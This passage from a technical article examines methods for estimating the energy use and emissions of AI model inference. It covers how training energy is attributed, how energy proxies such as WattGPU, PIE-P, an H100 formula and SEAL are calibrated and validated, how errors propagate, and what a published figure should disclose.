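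Llopis-Garcia therefore reports all development on a separate line, as a multiple of the energy used to serve the model. The available estimates of that multiple are 0.67, from a 2022 paper by Patterson and colleagues at Google; 1.5, from the Sustainable AI Group; and 2.5, from Epoch AI's analysis of OpenAI's spending in 2024. Masley's assumption that training takes 40% of US AI energy also implies a multiple of 0.67.

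These multiples raise the energy of the 0.24 Wh prompt to 0.40, 0.60 or 0.84 Wh. At Google's location-based factor, its electricity emissions rise from 0.083 g to between 0.14 and 0.29 g, so including development can change the estimate more than switching from grid electricity to gas power.

This approach doesn't require a guess about future use, because it compares the energy a company uses for development with the energy it uses to serve its models over the same period. But it attributes the development of unfinished models to today's users, and the estimate of 2.5 is a ratio of spending used as a ratio of energy. The approach also divides development energy among models in proportion to their serving energy, which probably assigns too little to the largest models and too much to small ones.

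When developers train a small model on a larger model's output, they must also decide how much of the larger model's energy use to attribute to the small one. Bistline and colleagues propose counting the energy used to generate that output, but not the energy used to train the larger model. They compare this to recycled aluminium, whose footprint includes the emissions from reprocessing but not those from the original smelting.

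## Calibrating a proxy and stating its error

Any error in an energy estimate carries over to the carbon figure based on it. The size of that error is hard to establish for a closed model.

### Calibration, validation and transfer

Calibration means using metered systems to fit the conversion from a proxy to energy. Validation means testing that conversion on other metered systems. Transfer means applying it to a closed service, where only the provider can check the result with a meter.

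Suppose an analyst meters open models with 10, 20 and 40 billion parameters on a server that handles 64 requests at once. The models use 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 joules per output token, so the analyst fits a factor of 0.01 joules per token per billion parameters. For a 30-billion-parameter model left out of the fit, the factor predicts 0.30 joules per token. The model actually uses 0.33, so the prediction is 9% too low.

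The analyst then guesses that a closed model has 100 billion parameters and estimates 1 joule per token. If the model has 200 billion parameters and runs in batches of 32, it might use 3.6 joules per token. The 9% error was correct for models whose parameter count and batch size were known, but the analyst knew neither for the closed model.

A formula can fit its data very closely and still hold only over a narrow range. Wang and colleagues measured Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and found that energy rose almost linearly with size. The linear fit had an R² of 0.998, meaning it accounted for 99.8% of the variation in energy. But all the models came from one family, and every request had 64 input and 256 output tokens. Another of their formulas, 1.72 joules per output token minus 6.48 joules, gives negative energy for answers of three tokens or fewer.

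A factor fitted at one answer length or batch size can also be wrong at another. Vellaisamy and colleagues found that longer outputs can raise energy per request while lowering energy per token, because they spread fixed energy over more tokens.

### What the test leaves out

Validation error depends on how much the test cases differ from those used in the fit. *WattGPU* (Fadel Argerich, Fürst and Patiño-Martínez, 2026) predicted a GPU's average power from published specifications of the chip and the model, using data on 42 open models and eight kinds of Nvidia server GPU. It kept repeated runs of the same chip and model together when splitting the data, so that no test case had a near-copy in the fitting data.

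In *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallelized LLM Inference With PIE-P*, Dutt, Choi and colleagues (2025) predicted the energy used by models split across several GPUs and checked the predictions with an external power meter.

| Study | Left out of the fit | Average or median error |
|---|---|---|
| WattGPU, power on a server | A pairing of a known chip and a known model | 5.5% |
| WattGPU, power on a server | A model | 6.7% |
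| WattGPU, power on a server | A kind of chip | 13.5% |
| PIE-P, energy | Some of the measurements | 17.6% |
| PIE-P, energy | A model size | 20.0% |
| PIE-P, energy | A whole model family | 24 to 28% |

WattGPU's errors are for power, but energy also depends on time. When the chip was fully loaded, the median error for an unseen kind of chip was 3.4% for power but 24.9% for the time per token. The study also covers only models with up to 27 billion parameters, all of them dense, meaning they use every parameter for every token. Its "high load" was a request rate of 0.33, probably per second (one request every three seconds), which is far below the rate at a large commercial service.

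An outsider couldn't use PIE-P on a closed service, because PIE-P needs the GPU's energy reading as an input. Dutt and colleagues also tested a formula that needs only input and output token counts, which an outsider can often get. Its average error was 59%, even though they had fitted it to measurements from their machine.

A more realistic test, which neither of these studies ran, would give the estimator only what a customer can see. The operator of a metered server would disclose the token counts and response times but hide the chip, the batch size and the number of parameters.

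### The H100 method

Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Watt-hours*, estimate the GPU energy of a request on an H100 without running the model. They add the energy of arithmetic to the energy of moving data in and out of the chip's memory:

*energy = operations × 0.52 picojoules + bits moved × 11.68 picojoules × inefficiency factor*

A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule. Both energy values come from earlier measurements of GPU hardware. Six more constants describe how much of the model the chip has to fetch, the overhead of reading the KV cache and the inefficiency of the memory. Vartziotis and colleagues fitted these to energy measurements of language models published by Caravaca and colleagues, then compared their estimates with measurements from the same study. Each request has 500 input and 500 output tokens:

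| Model size | Measured | Estimated | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.0093 Wh | 0.0118 Wh | +27% |
| 24 billion | 0.0263 Wh | 0.0324 Wh | +23% |
| 70 billion | 0.1792 Wh | 0.1707 Wh | −5% |
| 72 billion | 0.2333 Wh | 0.1707 Wh | −27% |

These errors show only how well the formula fits its calibration source, because Vartziotis and colleagues held back no measurements for validation. A formula with six adjustable constants can come close to four measurements even if its physical assumptions are wrong. The last two rows use the same estimate, so the table compares only three separate results.

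The formula overestimates energy for the small models and underestimates it for the largest one. Measured energy rises 25-fold from the first row to the last, while estimated energy rises 14-fold. Four data points are too few to establish a trend, but they don't support using the formula for a much larger model.

Some of its assumptions are also doubtful. The formula counts six operations per parameter for each token, whereas Epoch AI and Fadel Argerich and colleagues count two. Six is the usual number for training, which also requires a backward pass through the model. If the formula used two and nothing else changed, all four estimates would be 23 to 44% below the measurements, so the fitted constants are probably compensating for a threefold overcount of operations.

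They also depend on an unstated assumption about batching. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the formula implies that the chip fetches about 4% of the weights once for the whole request. A chip serving one user has to fetch nearly all the weights for every output token. At 11.68 picojoules per bit, that takes 1.5 joules per token, or 0.21 Wh for 500 tokens, which is more than 20 times the measured energy. The measured requests almost certainly shared the chip with many others, although Vartziotis and colleagues describe their calculation as one request running alone.

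The method therefore works for rough comparisons of dense models with about 8 to 72 billion parameters, running on H100 chips with 16-bit weights and a load similar to that in the calibration data. Vartziotis and colleagues advise recalibrating it for other chips, serving software or batching. The method leaves out the energy used by the rest of the server and the building.

They also acknowledge that it doesn't fully capture mixture-of-experts models, but in their list of estimates they treat OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a mixture of experts, as if all 120 billion parameters were active. Niu and colleagues found that using only two experts per token cut energy per token by a factor of two to three compared with dense models of similar accuracy. Closed models are outside the method's tested range because their size, design, chips and batch size are all unknown.

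### SEAL

SEAL, a tool from the consulting company Accenture, is meant for closed models as well as open ones. In *SEALing the Gap*, Pathania, Mehra and colleagues (2026) merged a public leaderboard of open models' energy use and speed with another of their test scores. This gave them 3,042 observations of models with up to 111 billion parameters.

SEAL predicts energy from token counts, model size, the kind of GPU, the time per input and output token, and test scores. Batch size isn't among its inputs. Pathania and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, which means fitting on nine-tenths of the data, testing on the rest, and repeating until every observation has served as a test case. They built separate versions for models inside the 111-billion-parameter range and for larger ones:

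| Stage | Error inside the size range | Error of the version for larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 5.4% | 24.9% |
| Decode | 7.0% | 31.6% |

The low errors inside the range may understate SEAL's true error. The leaderboard includes results for the same model in several hardware and software setups, and Pathania and colleagues don't report keeping all of a model's results in either the training data or the test data. If they split the data at random, SEAL could have been trained on one result for a model and tested on a nearly identical one.

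The data contain no models above 111 billion parameters, so the errors for larger models come only from models up to that size. The decode version for larger models has an R² of 0.986 despite its 31.6% error. R² depends mostly on the largest values, so a formula can have a high R² while being far off on the smaller ones.

Pathania and colleagues also checked SEAL against outside measurements of two models from Meta's 2023 Llama 2 family, using a prompt of 38 tokens and an answer of 64:

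| Model | Measured | SEAL's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 350 joules | 426 joules | +21.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 602 joules | 707 joules | +17.4% |

They report errors of 19.5% and 16.0%, apparently because they divided the difference by the midpoint of the measured and estimated values. This is a real validation, but it covers only two small, old models from one family and one short request.

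SEAL estimates 6.7 joules per output token for the 7-billion-parameter model, while the measurements behind the H100 method give 0.067 joules for an 8-billion-parameter model. Both methods came within 30% of their own reference data, yet their figures for models of similar size differ a hundredfold. The chips and answer lengths also differ, but batching probably explains most of the gap. SEAL could overstate the energy use of large commercial services many times over, and using response times wouldn't correct this.

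For closed models, Pathania and colleagues suggest taking the model's size from public sources and assuming it runs on a popular GPU, which adds errors that their tests don't cover. Test scores are also a risky input, since Yang and Armour found at least twelvefold differences in energy per correct answer between configurations with similar scores. SEAL is best used for open models below 111 billion parameters running under conditions like those on the leaderboard. Its developers call it an early version and plan wider tests.

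### How errors multiply

Bottom-up estimates multiply and divide several uncertain numbers. Suppose throughput is uncertain by a factor of 3, meaning the true value probably lies between a third of the estimate and three times it. The token count is uncertain by a factor of 2, power by 1.5 and PUE by 1.15. Multiplying all four factors gives 10.4, but the result would be off by that much only if every error were at its limit and pushed the result in the same direction.

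If the errors are independent, some will partly cancel. The usual method takes the logarithm of each factor, squares it, adds the squares, takes the square root and converts back:

*exp √((ln 3)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 1.15)²) ≈ 3.9*

An estimate of 0.3 Wh would then have a range of about 0.08 to 1.2 Wh. Throughput accounts for most of it:

| Input | Uncertainty | Share of the total (squared logarithms) | Combined factor if this input were known exactly |
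|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput | 3 | 64% | 2.3 |
| Tokens | 2 | 26% | 3.3 |
| Power | 1.5 | 9% | 3.7 |
| PUE | 1.15 | 1% | 3.9 |

Finding out a data centre's exact PUE would barely narrow the estimate, while a good throughput figure would narrow it a lot.

Treating the errors in throughput and token count as independent is a strong assumption. Longer answers than expected also lower throughput, because fewer requests fit in a batch, and both errors make the estimate too low. If the two errors were perfectly correlated, the combined factor would rise from 3.9 to 6.3.

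### Random error and shared bias

Random errors partly cancel when an analyst adds up many requests, because some estimates are too high and others too low. In *Attention to Detail* (2026), a study of serving settings, repeated energy measurements of the same setup typically varied by about 4%. Random error falls with the square root of the number of runs, so averaging 100 such runs would cut it to about 0.4%.

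A bias that affects every request doesn't shrink. Suppose an estimate has a random error of 50% per request, and the conversion factor is also 30% too high:

| Requests | Random error | Shared bias | Typical combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 58% |
| 100 | 5% | 30% | 30.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 30% | 30% |

Most of the uncertainty about a closed service is shared across requests. If an analyst has the wrong throughput, power or PUE, the estimate for a million requests is off by the same factor as the estimate for one. Differences in token counts between requests average out, but a wrong guess about the average count doesn't. A customer with exact token counts removes that uncertainty, which lowers the combined factor in the example from 3.9 to 3.3. Meter errors can be shared too, since a method fitted to a faulty power sensor reproduces the fault in every estimate.

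### What a narrow interval can omit

A published interval covers only the uncertainties its author included. For the token-based method, Llopis-Garcia ran 20,000 simulations that varied the overheads, hardware emissions, training term and token weights. The central estimate for a mid-class model is 0.039 kilograms of emissions per million billed tokens, and 90% of the simulated results lie between 0.032 and 0.050.

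That interval doesn't account for the choice of test setup. Averaging the suitable setups gives 0.107 kilograms, more than twice the interval's upper end. Llopis-Garcia reports this figure separately because it reflects a different choice of operating conditions, not random variation in an input.

The error range also leaves out the choice of model class. For a hypothetical firm of 200 people, the method gives 8.5 kilograms of emissions a year from AI services with token data or message counts, with an interval of 7.0 to 11.1. Moving every model up one class, except those already in the top class, raises the total to 26.1 kilograms, and moving every model down one lowers it to 2.5. Including all model development gives 18.5 kilograms, but that figure has a wider boundary, so it doesn't belong in the original estimate's error range.

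CLEER matches closed models to measured open ones. According to Llopis-Garcia, it treats statistical and systematic uncertainty separately, and its compounded uncertainty is +62%. A wrong match could still cause a larger error.

### Restating published estimates

Llopis-Garcia made published figures for energy per query comparable by calculating what the token-based method would give for the same token counts, including the energy used by the server, idle machines and the building. For example, Jegham and colleagues reported 0.42 Wh for a request with 100 input and 300 output tokens. The token-based method gives 0.058 Wh for that request on a mid-class model, so the published figure is 7.2 times as high.

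Google and Altman didn't publish token counts, so Llopis-Garcia tried two lengths for each:

| Published figure | Input and output tokens | Multiple of the mid-class estimate | Multiple of the frontier-class estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jegham and colleagues, 0.42 Wh | 100 and 300 | 7.2 | not matched |
| Oviedo and colleagues, 0.31 Wh | 500 and 300 | not matched | 1.05 |
| Google, 0.24 Wh | 928 and 282 | 2.4 | 0.65 |
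| Google, 0.24 Wh | 100 and 300 | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| Altman, 0.34 Wh | 928 and 282 | 3.4 | 0.93 |
| Altman, 0.34 Wh | 100 and 300 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

Figures that could describe a mid-class model are thus 2.4 to 7.2 times the method's estimate, and figures that could describe a frontier-class model are 0.7 to 1.6 times its estimate. Llopis-Garcia concludes that the mid-class estimate is more likely too low than too high.

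The better agreement for frontier models is weak evidence, because the Google and Altman figures appear in both columns. Nobody outside the companies knows which model class those figures describe. Compared with Google's 0.24 Wh, the method's estimate appears 2.4 times too low if Gemini's median prompt went to a mid-class model, and about 1.5 times too high if it went to a frontier model.

Assigning GPT-4o to a class is also a judgement. Llopis-Garcia puts it in the middle class because of its price, but acknowledges that the energy estimate by Jegham and colleagues would place it in the frontier class or above. That would reduce the multiple from 7.2 to 1.9.

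The boundaries also still differ. The 0.31 Wh from Oviedo and colleagues excludes idle machines, which Llopis-Garcia's method includes. Mistral's figure is for carbon, so it isn't in either energy range. It is 4.7 to 8.3 times Llopis-Garcia's frontier-class carbon estimate, even though it uses the French grid, which is about nine times cleaner than the world average that Llopis-Garcia uses.

The comparison tests whether the method is consistent with other published figures, but not whether it is accurate, because most of those figures are estimates themselves. Google's figure is metered, but the model and token counts behind it are unknown. It also isn't fully independent of the method, since Llopis-Garcia took the allowance for idle machines from the same Google study.

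Llopis-Garcia says that "accuracy against metered energy is untested". The paper's software runs 1,922 checks that the printed numbers match the dataset. These checks can catch copying errors but not a wrong assumption about how a provider runs its servers. Testing accuracy would require metered energy from a commercial service, along with the model and the token counts.

### What a usable figure must state

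Llopis-Garcia proposes detailed disclosure rules for company accounts. For a single published figure, a shorter list would let readers judge it and compare it with others:

- the functional unit, and whether the figure is a mean, a median or one example
- the model, its version and the date
- the number of uncached input, cached input and output tokens, including hidden reasoning
- the measurement boundary, with idle capacity and PUE given separately
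- the chips and the load on them, or the assumptions about both
- whether someone metered the energy and, if not, the calibration data, the error on held-out systems and the range of conditions tested
- the uncertainty range, what it covers, and the result under the main alternative assumptions
- for carbon, the carbon intensity, its year and whether it is location-based or market-based
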